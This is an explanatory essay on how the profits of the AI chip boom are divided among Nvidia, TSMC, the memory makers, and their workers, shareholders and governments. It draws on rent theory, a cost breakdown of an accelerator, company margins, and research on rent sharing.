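# Who Captures the Profits of the AI Boom in the Semiconductor Supply Chain

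## Rents, profits and the three claimants on them

The AI boom in semiconductors is the surge in sales, prices and profits that began when technology companies started filling data centers with chips for artificial intelligence. The supply chain consists of chip designers, chip manufacturers and the makers of the memory these chips depend on. A few of these companies hold positions that rivals cannot quickly copy, and their profits have risen far above what they need to stay in business. Workers, shareholders and governments all claim a share of those profits, most openly in South Korea, home to two of the three big memory makers. Economists have argued about gains of this kind since the nineteenth century, and their terms are useful here because the parties often disagree about what kind of income they are dividing as well as how to divide it.

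### Memory chips and slow supply

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models; Nvidia's data-center chips are the best known. It performs many simple calculations at once but sits idle when data arrive late from the memory chips. The common kind of memory chip, DRAM, is the short-term memory in laptops and phones, while NAND flash keeps data even with the power off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of connected DRAM chips that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. By 2027, one Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is as much memory as in 24 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

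According to CSIS, three firms control 95 percent of world supply: Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. All three have shifted capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM, so makers of laptops, phones and cars have also run short, and prices have risen for everyone.

Memory makers cannot quickly increase output. Micron's annual report for fiscal 2025 notes that memory factories generally run 24 hours a day, seven days a week, so manufacturers can't raise production by adding shifts. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* estimates that a new plant takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output. Builders must put up the shell, install the equipment and qualify the process, and even then the share of working chips rises slowly. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*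 includes a forecast that supply will cover only about 60 percent of HBM demand at the end of 2027. Closing the gap would require output to grow roughly 12 percent a year, but projected growth is 7.5 percent.

The same delay produces slumps. High prices lead several firms to build at once, and the new capacity can arrive after demand has cooled. TechInsights argues that AI has broken this cycle because buyers of AI servers would rather pay more than go without. Micron was more cautious, warning investors that prices could fall if worldwide supply grew without matching demand. It added that its customers were generally reluctant to sign long contracts at fixed prices. Multiyear contracts have since become part of the market, and Micron announced a set of "Strategic Customer Agreements" in 2026, but prices have swung sharply in both directions for most of the industry's history.

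### Rent and quasi-rent

Economic rent is income above the minimum needed to keep a worker, an investor or a firm in its present use. If an engineer would stay for $100,000 and earns $130,000, then $30,000 is rent. Quasi-rent is the income above running costs that an owner of capacity earns only because capacity cannot expand quickly. The owner may need this income to recover past investment.

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall explained the difference by imagining a shower of meteoric stones, harder than diamonds and useful in every workshop. If the stones never wear out and nobody can find more, their owners' income is pure rent, because it depends on demand and not on the cost of getting another stone. If the stones are brittle and anyone can fetch replacements cheaply, the owners earn only ordinary interest on their outlay. If people can replace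 the stones, but only slowly, the owners' income behaves like rent until the replacements arrive, and the same is true of income from memory plants.

A hypothetical plant shows why the difference between quasi-rent and economic rent matters. It costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $3 billion a year to run. Investors built it because they expected it to earn $12.5 billion above running costs over its life, enough to return their $10 billion plus the $2.5 billion they could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Revenue is $3.5 billion in each of two slump years, $4.5 billion in a middling year, and then $8 billion in each of two shortage years. Income above running costs is therefore $0.5 billion, $0.5 billion, $1.5 billion, $5 billion and $5 billion, which adds up to $12.5 billion. The plant looks highly profitable in each shortage year, when it earns $5 billion of quasi-rent,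 but it earns no economic rent over its life. If revenue had been $11 billion in each shortage year, the total would have been $18.5 billion, including $6 billion of economic rent.

Real slumps are at least this severe. Asia Business Daily's *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix* reports that SK hynix's operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won (about $19 billion) in 2018 to 7.0 trillion won in 2022, and SK hynix's *Reports first quarterly profit in a year, backed by demand recovery* (2024) puts its 2023 loss at 7.7 trillion won. Firms keep their plants running in such years because the buildings and machines are already there, so a firm that covers wages, materials and power loses less by producing than by stopping. Marshall observed that an industry can go on for a year or more with its fixed plant working "for nothing". He also described solid firms that earn 50 percent on their capital in one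 year and so make up for lean years "past and to come". He was warning about company promoters who sell shares on the strength of the best year, but the warning applies equally to a union or a finance ministry that bases its claim on such a year.

Part of the present windfall may be rent proper rather than catch-up. Quasi-rent should fade once builders have had time to add capacity, and any excess profit that remains after that is rent proper. The three firms with 95 percent of supply have some chance of keeping prices high for longer, particularly as American restrictions hamper their Chinese challengers. Telling the two apart requires adding up returns over a full cycle, including the capital of the memory makers that failed, and the current cycle has not finished.

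### From revenue to dividends

The parties bargain over accounting profit, which is neither of these. Operating profit is revenue less the costs of running the business, before interest and corporate tax. Those costs include depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the price of a plant over its working life, but not the return shareholders could have earned elsewhere. A firm can therefore report a substantial operating profit and earn no economic rent.

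The table shows how a hypothetical company divides 100 units of revenue in a good year, first without a bonus and then with a bonus equal to 10 percent of pre-bonus operating profit. Both cases use a hypothetical tax rate of 25 percent, and bonuses are tax-deductible.

| | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Materials, power, ordinary pay, depreciation | −40 | −40 |
| Bonus | 0 | −6 |
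| **Operating profit** | **60** | **54** |
| Interest | −2 | −2 |
| Corporate tax | −14.5 | −13 |
| **Net profit** | **43.5** | **39** |

The company deducts the bonus as a cost before calculating operating profit. Korean companies follow a local version of the rules written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 19 Employee Benefits* requires a company to record profit-sharing "not as a distribution of profit but as an expense", because the company owes the money for employees' service, not because of a transaction with its owners. The committee that interprets the standard took the same position on a law requiring a company to share 10 percent of its profit with employees.

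Because the bonus is deducted before corporate tax, workers gain 6 units but shareholders lose only 4.5. The state gives up the other 1.5 in corporate tax, though it gets some or all of that back through income tax on the bonuses. A contract also has to specify whether the percentage applies to profit before or after the bonus is deducted. Here, a tenth of profit after the bonus would be about 5.5 units instead of 6.

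The board decides what to do with the remaining 39. Directors can pay dividends, buy back shares or invest in new projects (Mehrotra and Morck, 2017, *Governance and Stakeholders*). They can also cut or skip the dividend as they like. Spending on a new plant reduces operating profit later, through depreciation, rather than in the year the cash goes out.

Korean companies currently calculate operating profit as revenue minus the cost of sales and selling and administrative costs. From January 2027, it will include all income and expenses except those from investing, financing, tax and discontinued operations. According to Forvis Mazars' *K-IFRS operating profit changes from 2027*, this should add gains on selling equipment, write-downs, some currency gains and losses, and donations. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission to Adopt IFRS 18 Without Modification* reports that Korea's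 financial regulator will require companies to publish the old figure in the notes to their accounts for at least three years. The change matters to anyone whose contract entitles them to a percentage of operating profit, because the two definitions can produce different amounts.

A yearly bonus also fits badly with a cyclical industry. After depreciation of $2 billion a year, the five-year plant in the earlier example has operating losses of $1.5 billion, $1.5 billion and $0.5 billion, then two profits of $3 billion. Its lifetime profit is $2.5 billion, exactly the return its investors required. A bonus of a tenth of operating profit in good years, with nothing handed back in bad ones, costs $0.6 billion, or nearly a quarter of lifetime profit. Investors who expected this would want higher prices or lower basic pay before they built the plant.

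### The bargaining formula

Labor economists have a standard way to describe how workers come to share in a firm's surplus. Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2016), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, write it as

w = b + γ × (Q / N)

Here w is pay per worker, b is the outside wage (what the worker could earn elsewhere), N is the number of workers, and γ, the Greek letter gamma, is the fraction of the surplus that workers obtain. Q is the surplus itself:

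Q = VA − bN − rK

VA is value added, or revenue minus purchased materials. K is the firm's capital, and r is the yearly cost of that capital. Card and colleagues call Q a quasi-rent, but it is closer to economic rent as defined above because they deduct the cost of capital.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, value added of $300 million, an outside wage of $50,000 and capital that costs $100 million a year. The surplus is 300 − 50 − 100 = $150 million, or $150,000 per worker. If γ is 0.2, pay is $50,000 + $30,000 = $80,000. The owners keep the other four fifths, $120,000 per worker, on top of the normal return on their capital. If a shortage then doubles value added to $600 million, the surplus per worker triples to $450,000 and pay rises 75 percent to $140,000. That is a much larger raise than firms typically give. Most of the studies that Card and colleagues trust imply a raise of 5 to 15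 percent when value added doubles.

The formula comes from a model in which workers bargain as a group. Let x be their total gain over the outside wage, so that the owners get Q − x. The two sides settle on the x that maximizes x^γ × (Q − x)^(1−γ), which is x = γQ. The model takes the surplus as given. But once a plant is built, its owners cannot take their money back, and workers may bargain as if the capital had cost nothing. In the example, they would then treat the surplus as $250,000 per worker, and pay would rise to $100,000, with the extra coming out of the return on the plant. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It also hurts future workers, because investors who expect it build less.

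The ability to wait raises γ. *Back to the Surplus* (2022) treats the formula as the limit of a bargaining process in which the two sides take turns making offers. The side with fewer resources or poorer alternatives is less able to hold out, so it gets the smaller share. A strike threat raises γ by making delay expensive for the owners, and should matter most in a shortage, when a plant already running around the clock cannot make up lost output. Scarce skills also raise γ, because the firm cannot replace the people who walk out.

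Whether workers are organized also affects their pay. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) splits the wage premium from collective bargaining into a part due to labor's greater power and a part due to a change in the total surplus, which can raise pay even where power is the same. Law determines who may bargain, over what, and whether a strike is legal. German law also gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Mehrotra and Morck cite studies that link this to lower share valuations. A higher γ would lower valuations, but so would bad decisions by these boards.

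Rivals' offers mostly raise b. If a competitor will pay the workers in the example $70,000, the surplus shrinks to $130 million and pay rises from $80,000 to $96,000 with γ unchanged. Pay follows such offers more closely at some firms than at others, and *Wage Dispersion, On-the-Job Search, and Stochastic Match Productivity* (2025) models this by making pay a weighted mix of productivity in the present job and the outside option. The weight on the outside option increases with the room for counteroffers.

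### What each claimant can argue

Company law usually treats shareholders as the residual claimants, entitled to what is left after the firm has made all its contractual payments. They bear the risk, since directors can lawfully pay them nothing. The usual argument for running firms for shareholders, as Mehrotra and Morck present it, adds that a firm run for those paid last will normally pay everyone else. But the normal return already includes compensation for risk, and economic rent is by definition what remains after that return, so bearing risk justifies less than shareholders tend to claim. Mehrotra and Morck write that shareholders "have no obvious claim" to the rent. The law professor Sung Eun Kim, in the *Chapman Law Review*, calls it a policy choice to identify the residual claimant by profit alone, when one could also consider who invests in the firm or who stands to lose. Mehrotra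 and Morck still see a practical merit in running firms for shareholders, because a board told to serve everyone has an ill-defined task, and insiders can use the vagueness to serve themselves.

Workers can claim to deserve a share of the profits because they make the product, and many have spent years on skills that are worth less at any other firm. They also have bargaining power because they can stop production, and γ measures only that power. A technician at a subcontractor may contribute as much to a working chip as someone on the chipmaker's payroll, but N in the formula counts only workers who are party to the bargaining. Employees do not refund past bonuses in a slump, although they may lose future bonuses or their jobs.

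The state supplied roads, power, schools and often cash. The American CHIPS Act of 2022, for instance, set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. Corporate tax already gives the state a share of every profitable year, so a case for taking more has to rest on something other taxpayers don't get, such as a subsidy to a particular firm. How much the state can take without harm depends on the kind of income. In Marshall's example, a tax on printing presses at first changes neither the output of printing nor its price, and only takes part of what the existing presses earn. As the old presses wear out, printers replace fewer of them, and the price of printing rises. A tax on the irreplaceable stones, by contrast, falls on their owner and does not change the number of stones.

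## How the price of one AI accelerator is divided among the firms that make it

Workers, shareholders and governments can share only the profit that a firm doesn't lose to its customers and suppliers. Several firms help make each AI accelerator. Nvidia, based in California, designs the chip but owns no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures the processor, partly on machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory, TSMC joins it to the processor, and Nvidia sells the result. The prices these firms charge each other determine how the profit is divided among them.

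### Taking a product apart

Researchers developed a way to trace such profits by studying Apple's products. In *Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains?*, Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden (2010) started with a list of an iPod's parts and their estimated prices. They subtracted the cost of parts and assembly from Apple's selling price to get Apple's gross margin, then used the main suppliers' accounts to estimate how much each supplier kept. A video iPod sold for $299 in 2005, of which Apple kept about $80. The most expensive part was a Toshiba hard drive at about $73, of which Toshiba kept only about $19 after the cost of making it. Brand-name notebook makers kept a smaller share than Apple did, while Microsoft and Intel earned high margins on software and processors that were hard to replace.

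*Capturing Value in Global Networks* (2011), by the same three researchers, applied the method to newer products. Apple kept 58.5 percent of the price of an iPhone 4 and about 30 percent of the price of an iPad. Korean suppliers' profits were roughly 5 percent of the iPhone's price and 7 percent of the iPad's, and Chinese factory workers' pay was about 2 percent of each.

The method is good at separating the cost of a part from the profit on it, but its profit estimate for any single part is less reliable because it applies a supplier's company-wide margin to everything the supplier sells. Gross margin also overstates what a design firm has left, because the firm must still pay for research, marketing and administration. Each result describes one product at one moment, a serious limitation when memory prices can double within a year.

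### One Nvidia B200

The B200 is part of Blackwell, the generation of accelerators Nvidia sold in volume in 2025. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* is the most detailed public estimate of what such a chip costs Nvidia. The table compares that estimate with a price of $35,000, the midpoint of the reported $30,000 to $40,000 range. "Other parts" is Epoch's total minus the other listed items.

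| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 8% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 3% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 3% |
| Other parts | $500 | 1% |
| **Nvidia's gross margin** | **$28,600** | **82%** |

A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and the B200 has two. TSMC prints dies on wafers and cuts them out. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60 percent of the dies work. The $900 in the table for two dies implies about 38 working dies per wafer. Epoch AI also assumes that memory costs about $15 a gigabyte.

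Packaging means mounting the dies and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC doesn't publish a price for it, so Epoch started from TSMC's total packaging revenue, estimated Nvidia's share, and divided by the number of Blackwell chips. When a package fails, the dies and memory inside are lost. Epoch put the success rate between 65 and 95 percent, so these losses could cost between $420 and $1,700 per chip.

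About three quarters of the value lost this way is memory, which Nvidia has to replace. Including the replacement memory, memory makers receive about $3,700 for every B200 that Nvidia can sell, and TSMC about $2,200.

Epoch simulated the cost many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and got a range of $5,700 to $7,300, according to Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*. The selling price is less certain because it comes from a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He later clarified that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip, as Tom's Hardware reported. Pairing the highest cost with the lowest price gives Nvidia a gross margin of 76 percent, and the opposite pairing gives 86 percent. Nvidia's actual margin across all its products is about 75 percent, partly because servers and racks include parts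 on which it probably earns less.

The table leaves out development costs, but including them would change the division of the price only slightly. Huang put them at more than $10 billion for this generation, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips in Epoch's model, $10 billion comes to a little over $2,000 each.

In 2025 Nvidia kept about four fifths of the price, a larger share than Apple kept of an iPhone 4. Memory was the biggest cost. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52 percent of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. If all the component cost estimates are off by as much as Epoch considers plausible, the share would be 42 to 62 percent in early 2024 and 54 to 73 percent in late 2025, so the increase is more certain than its exact size.

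### Profit moves to the memory makers

The next table gives operating margins (operating profit as a percentage of revenue) for the third quarter of each year. Nvidia's quarter runs from August to October.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 47% | 80% |
| Samsung's chip division | 21% | 72% |
| Nvidia | 63% | 67% |
| TSMC | 51% | 56–58% (forecast) |

*SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($79 billion) and operating profit of 83.3 trillion won. SK hynix's 2025 margin is derived from the growth rates in the same article. Samsung's figures come from *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期* (鲍, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that puts the chip division's operating profit at 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion). Nvidia's margins come from NVIDIA (2025) and *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력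 강화* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean site iNews24. TSMC's earlier margin comes from TSMC (2025) and its forecast from TSMC (2026).

Nvidia's margin did not fall over the year, and its operating profit more than doubled to $77.5 billion, but the memory makers' profits grew much faster. The two Korean chip businesses together went from earning well under half as much as Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly twice as much a year later.

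Most of that gain came from ordinary DRAM and from storage for servers, phones and laptops, not from HBM, the memory inside accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the entire 2025 HBM market at about $35 billion, less than half of what SK hynix alone took in during one quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) reports that some prices for DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, had nearly quadrupled in a year, and that profit margins on HBM had fallen about 40 percentage points behind those on DDR5. A breakdown of one accelerator's price therefore leaves out much of what memory makers have gained from AI.

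### How a shortage becomes a profit

Having few competitors helps a supplier but doesn't guarantee an extraordinary margin. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and its operating margin in 2025 was about a third. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors and nearly all of the packaging capacity that accelerators need. Yet in *AI Value Capture*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) observed that neither TSMC nor Nvidia had raised prices much in response to the surge in demand, and called this a strategic mistake on TSMC's part. Micron's margin of 26 percent in the fiscal year to August 2025 is harder to interpret because it predates most of the rise in memory prices.

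Memory was the scarcest part in 2026. In late 2024 and early 2025, the tightest constraint had been packaging, and the four big accelerator designers used 98 to 99 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded quickly, and by the end of 2025 they were using 84 percent. Over the same period, demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caught up with supply. Epoch estimates that the four designers bought about 66 percent of the world's HBM in 2024 and about 90 percent in 2025. Nvidia alone bought 69 percent in 2025.

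The buyer also limits which suppliers it uses through qualification, which tests whether a supplier's memory runs fast enough and works reliably with the accelerator. Nvidia raised its speed target for HBM4, the generation used in its newest chips, to more than 11 gigabits per second. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would buy almost all its HBM4 from SK hynix and Samsung and leave out Micron, according to Finviz's *AI Gold Rush Lets Samsung Demand Premium For HBM4 Chips*. Analysts expected a split of about 70 to 30.

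Nvidia's qualification test can push a supplier's price down or up. Nvidia can hold the price down by threatening to qualify a rival, and a supplier with a weaker product has to accept less. TrendForce reports that Samsung sold the previous generation, HBM3E, for about 30 percent less than SK hynix did. But a demanding test also leaves fewer suppliers competing for Nvidia's orders. SK hynix obtained a price in the mid-$500s for a stack of HBM4, compared with the mid-$300s for HBM3E, and Samsung later sought about $700.

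The strongest pressure on HBM prices comes from competition with ordinary DRAM for factory time. Memory makers produce both on the same lines (S&P Global, 2026), and HBM yields less memory for the same factory time. Suppose the time needed to make one gigabyte of HBM could instead produce three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If ordinary DRAM earns $4 a gigabyte, HBM has to earn $12 a gigabyte to be worth making. If a shortage of laptop memory pushes the $4 up to $10, HBM has to earn $30, even though the accelerator hasn't changed.

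This adjustment takes time because the two products are sold on different terms. Ordinary memory sells either at spot prices, for immediate delivery, or under frequently renegotiated contracts, while HBM buyers usually agree prices once a year. So when DRAM prices rose sharply in late 2025, accelerator makers were still paying the HBM prices they had negotiated earlier, and memory makers earned more from their other customers.

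The next annual round at least partly closed that gap. On a call in October 2026, SK hynix's finance chief said that the company had settled prices and volumes for 2027 with its main customers, and that HBM's profitability would move meaningfully closer to that of ordinary DRAM (박, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). He gave no figure. Analysts forecast HBM price increases ranging from just over 50 percent to more than 100 percent. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources for the higher end, and *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) reports a Korean newspaper's forecast that the price of a stack will rise from $600 to $1,300.

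Each accelerator in Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, carries eight stacks of HBM4. Morgan Stanley expects large cloud companies to pay $55,000 per accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware. At $600 a stack, the memory costs $4,800, or 9 percent of that price. At $1,300 a stack, it costs $10,400, or 19 percent. The research firm Bernstein forecasts a still higher price of $53 a gigabyte, according to TrendForce, which would bring memory to about $15,300, or 28 percent. These calculations assume that Nvidia keeps its price fixed, which it does not intend to do.

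Published estimates of memory's share of complete Rubin systems are even further apart, mostly because they use different totals. Morgan Stanley puts memory at about 25 percent of the $7.8 million a buyer pays for a rack of 72 accelerators. TrendForce reports 29 percent of a $2.1 million bill for parts. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives 62 percent, but of a single board with two accelerators and one ordinary processor.

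### Long-term agreements and who bears the increase

Buyers who fear shortages now sign multiyear contracts. SK hynix says it has signed such contracts with 14 large cloud companies, and that they cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts include deposits and other terms to ensure that customers buy. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, although the total also covers other parts and manufacturing capacity.

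A long-term agreement gives the buyer a place in the queue and gives the seller some protection against a slump. How much protection depends on the price clause, because a contract that fixes only the quantity keeps the factory busy during a slump but doesn't keep it profitable. Once half of a factory's output is committed under such agreements, the remaining customers compete for less, and spot prices react more strongly to any change in demand.

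The new memory prices have started to affect Nvidia, which expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter after October 2026 because it can't easily raise prices on orders it has already accepted. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, the drop would reduce gross profit by about $4.4 billion. Nvidia plans to charge more for new orders and aims for a margin of 72 to 73 percent over the following fiscal year.

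Gross margin can fall while profit stays the same. A product that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a gross margin of 75 percent. If memory adds $5 to the cost and the seller raises the price by $5, it still makes $75, but its margin drops to 71.4 percent. To keep the margin at 75 percent, it would have to raise the price by $20. Nvidia could therefore meet its target and still pass the whole increase on to its customers. TrendForce cites a report that Nvidia plans to raise server prices by more than 15 percent in early 2027. Its smaller rival AMD has said it will share higher memory costs with its customers (이, 2026, *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담"*).

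Nvidia could profit from the memory shortage. In Rubin systems, some of the memory sits in sockets, so Nvidia can price it separately. Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia has secured more of this memory than anyone else and could reasonably resell it at a 60 percent gross margin. They add that charging more for memory carries less antitrust risk than charging more for the accelerator.

### A peak or a lasting rent

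SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, and Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027. Both companies benefit if customers believe this, since a buyer who expects years of scarcity will sign a long contract at a high price. Still, slow construction and the small number of suppliers support their forecasts, and the deposits make it more expensive for customers to back out.

The slump of 2023 is a problem for part of that argument, because the same three firms dominated memory then and new plants took just as long to build. Demand for phones and computers fell after the pandemic, customers used up the chips they had stockpiled, and prices collapsed, which hurt all three firms. SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won, and Samsung's chip division lost nearly twice as much. If this boom lasts longer, the reason will have to be something missing in 2023, and the candidates are demand from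 AI data centers and contracts that bind the buyer.

Supply is also responding, much as it did in earlier cycles. Samsung plans to invest 84.4 trillion won (about $64 billion) in 2026, including 76.8 trillion won for chips, up from a total of 52.7 trillion won in 2025. SK hynix expects to ship roughly a quarter more DRAM in the last quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. By early November its shares had lost more than half their value since the middle of the year, according to 钛媒体's *史上最好的一份财报*, although one quarter's profit was 1.77 times that of all of 2025. Share prices reflect expected profits, so a fall like this during a record quarter suggests that many investors think profits are near their peak. They may also worry about how much of the money will reach them.

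Profits can be temporary and still be far more than investors needed. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix earned enough about every nine days to cover its entire 2023 loss. Samsung's chip division made more operating profit in that quarter than it plans to invest in the whole year. A slump as bad as the last one would cancel only a small part of these gains, so a large part of them looks like economic rent rather than a delayed return on past investment. But margins of 80 percent depend on a shortage that the memory makers are themselves spending heavily to end, and are unlikely to survive a few years of new supply.

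Much depends on whether the buyers can keep paying. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google made operating profits in 2025, while OpenAI spent far more than it earned. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's yearly revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $44 billion since the start of the year. They put its gross margin on running its Claude models at over 70 percent, up from 38 percent. That margin excludes the cost of training new models, so a developer with a high gross margin can still lose money overall. Cloud companies depreciate accelerators over several years, so the memory prices of 2026 will still be reducing their profits when the new memory plants open.

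## How much of earlier windfalls reached workers

A firm that earns rents may share part of them with its workers by paying more than they could earn elsewhere. Economists call this rent sharing, and have measured it mostly at firms that never promised workers a fixed part of the profit. They report it in two ways. The rent-sharing elasticity is the percentage by which pay rises when profit or value added per worker rises by one percent. The pass-through share is the part of each extra dollar of profit that goes to pay, for example 30 cents. The same facts can produce a small elasticity and a large share, so the same study can be cited as evidence that workers received little or a lot.

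### Why profitable firms pay more

Profitable firms generally pay better than unprofitable ones, but this may be because they employ more able people. Card and colleagues estimated from Portuguese records that differences in workers' ability accounted for about 40 percent of the gap in hourly pay between more and less productive firms.

Following the same firm over time reduces this problem but leaves others. In *Wages, profits and rent sharing*, Blanchflower (1996) described two ways pay could follow profit without bargaining over rents. If demand rises across an industry and workers with the right skills are slow to arrive, employers bid up pay while profits are also rising. Workers and owners may also share risk, with workers accepting less in bad years in return for more in good ones, in which case they may gain nothing over a full cycle.

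A convincing study therefore needs an event that raises one firm's profit and affects its workers' pay only through that profit. Economists call such an event an instrument. They compare the change in pay after the event with the change at similar firms where it did not happen, and attribute the difference to the extra profit.

### Three decades of estimates

Van Reenen (1996), in *The Creation and Capture of Rents*, combined counts of major innovations by a group of British companies between 1945 and 1983 with the companies' share prices and accounts. Innovating firms paid higher average wages, but a firm's wages tended to fall when its rivals innovated. A general rise in demand for labor could not easily explain this pattern, because it would have raised pay at the rivals too. Using innovation as an instrument for quasi-rent, he found that pay rose 0.29 percent for each one percent rise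 in quasi-rent.

Van Reenen had only average pay for each firm, so some of the increase could have come from hiring more skilled people. Card and colleagues think this may have biased his estimate upward, although Van Reenen's rough calculation suggested it was not a major problem.

Card and colleagues surveyed 22 studies and found that estimates shrank as the data improved. The table gives average elasticities of wages with respect to value added per worker.

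| How researchers measured profit | How they measured pay | Average elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| For the whole industry | For individuals or as a firm average | 0.16 |
| For each firm | As a firm average | 0.15 |
| For each firm | For individual workers | 0.08 |

To make the studies comparable, Card and colleagues doubled any elasticity based on profit or quasi-rent. Suppose a firm has value added of $100, half of it rent. An extra $10 raises value added by 10 percent but rent by 20 percent. If pay then rises by one percent, its elasticity is 0.1 with respect to value added and 0.05 with respect to rent. Doubling Van Reenen's estimate gives 0.58, far above the averages in the table.

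Card and colleagues also tried several methods on the same Portuguese data. Comparing different firms gave elasticities of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, while following men who stayed at one firm from 2005 to 2009 gave about 0.06. Part of the drop comes from removing differences in skill, but part may come from firms protecting pay against temporary swings in profit. If so, studies of yearly changes are a poor guide to what workers get from a lasting gain.

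Allowing for the growth of each industry lowered the estimates for these men by a further 10 to 20 percent. Pay therefore seems to respond somewhat more when a whole industry booms than when one firm does well. The memory shortage has raised profits at all the big memory makers, so their workers could gain more than a study of gains at individual firms would predict. Some of that gain would come from employers competing for the same people.

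Firms may share rents with workers even without a union. In Card and colleagues' model, workers care about things besides pay, such as location, hours and workplace culture. An employer can't tell how much each person likes working there, so it offers everyone with the same skills the same wage. If the firm becomes more productive and wants more workers, it has to offer enough to attract people who like it less, and its existing staff get the raise too. By this reasoning, a chipmaker whose plant can't expand for years has less reason to raise pay when chip prices rise, unless its workers bargain for higher pay or rivals try to hire them.

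### Firms that won a patent and firms that did not

Few of the surveyed studies had a clear outside cause for the change in profit. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used the decisions of American patent examiners as such a cause. A patent gives a firm a legal monopoly on an invention and can produce rents for years.

The researchers linked patent applications to the tax records of firms and their employees. To find cases where one decision could make a real difference, they chose first-time applicants with revenue below $100 million. This left 9,732 firms, with a median of 17 employees. Within each technical field and application year, they compared firms whose application was initially allowed with firms whose application was initially rejected. Before the decisions, profits and pay were similar in the two groups and changing at similar rates. Within a field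 and year, a firm's size, profit and pay did not help predict the decision.

Most patents are worth little, so the researchers first estimated the value of each one. They measured how listed companies' share prices moved on the days those companies received patents, then used details such as the number of countries where a firm had applied to predict the value of patents at unlisted firms. Approval had a detectable effect on profit or pay only for the top fifth of applications by estimated value, 1,946 in all. The lack of a detectable effect among the rest makes it less likely that examiners were simply choosing firms that were about to grow.

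Approval of a valuable patent application increased the number of employees by about 22 percent and raised the firm's surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee per year. Pay rose by about $3,700 per employee, or 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. The 90 percent confidence interval is 10 to 57 cents, so workers clearly got a share, but its size is uncertain.

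The simple correlation between surplus and pay in the same data is only 16 cents on the dollar. Kline and colleagues explain how such a correlation could understate the share of gains that goes to workers. For example, a good new manager might make a firm both more productive and more pleasant to work at, allowing it to recruit at lower pay. Its surplus would then rise while its wages fell. Errors in measuring surplus could also lower the correlation. But given the uncertainty in the estimates, chance could explain the gap between 16 and 29 cents.

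The average raise hides large differences between employees:

| Employees | Estimated change in yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Already at the firm when it applied, and still there | +$7,800 |
| Hired that year | No detectable change |
| Men | +$5,900 |
| Women | No detectable change |
| Inventors | +$16,900 |
| Everyone except inventors | +$2,200 |
| Highest-paid quarter | +$8,100 |
| Other three quarters | No detectable change |

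The groups overlap, since many inventors were also well-paid men. Senior managers gained so much that their raises alone could account for the entire average increase. But among people who stayed at the firm, the gains went beyond executives and inventors. Those who had been in the upper half of the pay scale when the firm applied for the patent gained about 6 to 8 percent, while the lower half had no clear gain. Women who stayed may have gained about $2,700, but that estimate is imprecise. People who left did not keep the raise in their next job, which suggests that the patent had not simply revealed their ability to other employers.

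Kline and colleagues think firms shared the money to keep people who were hard to replace, so higher profits alone would not give easily replaced workers the same leverage. After an approval, pay rose for employees in the upper half of the pay scale, and these employees were also more likely to stay. The researchers estimate that replacing an experienced employee cost about as much as a new hire earned in a year, and that experienced employees received about 73 percent of that cost in extra pay.

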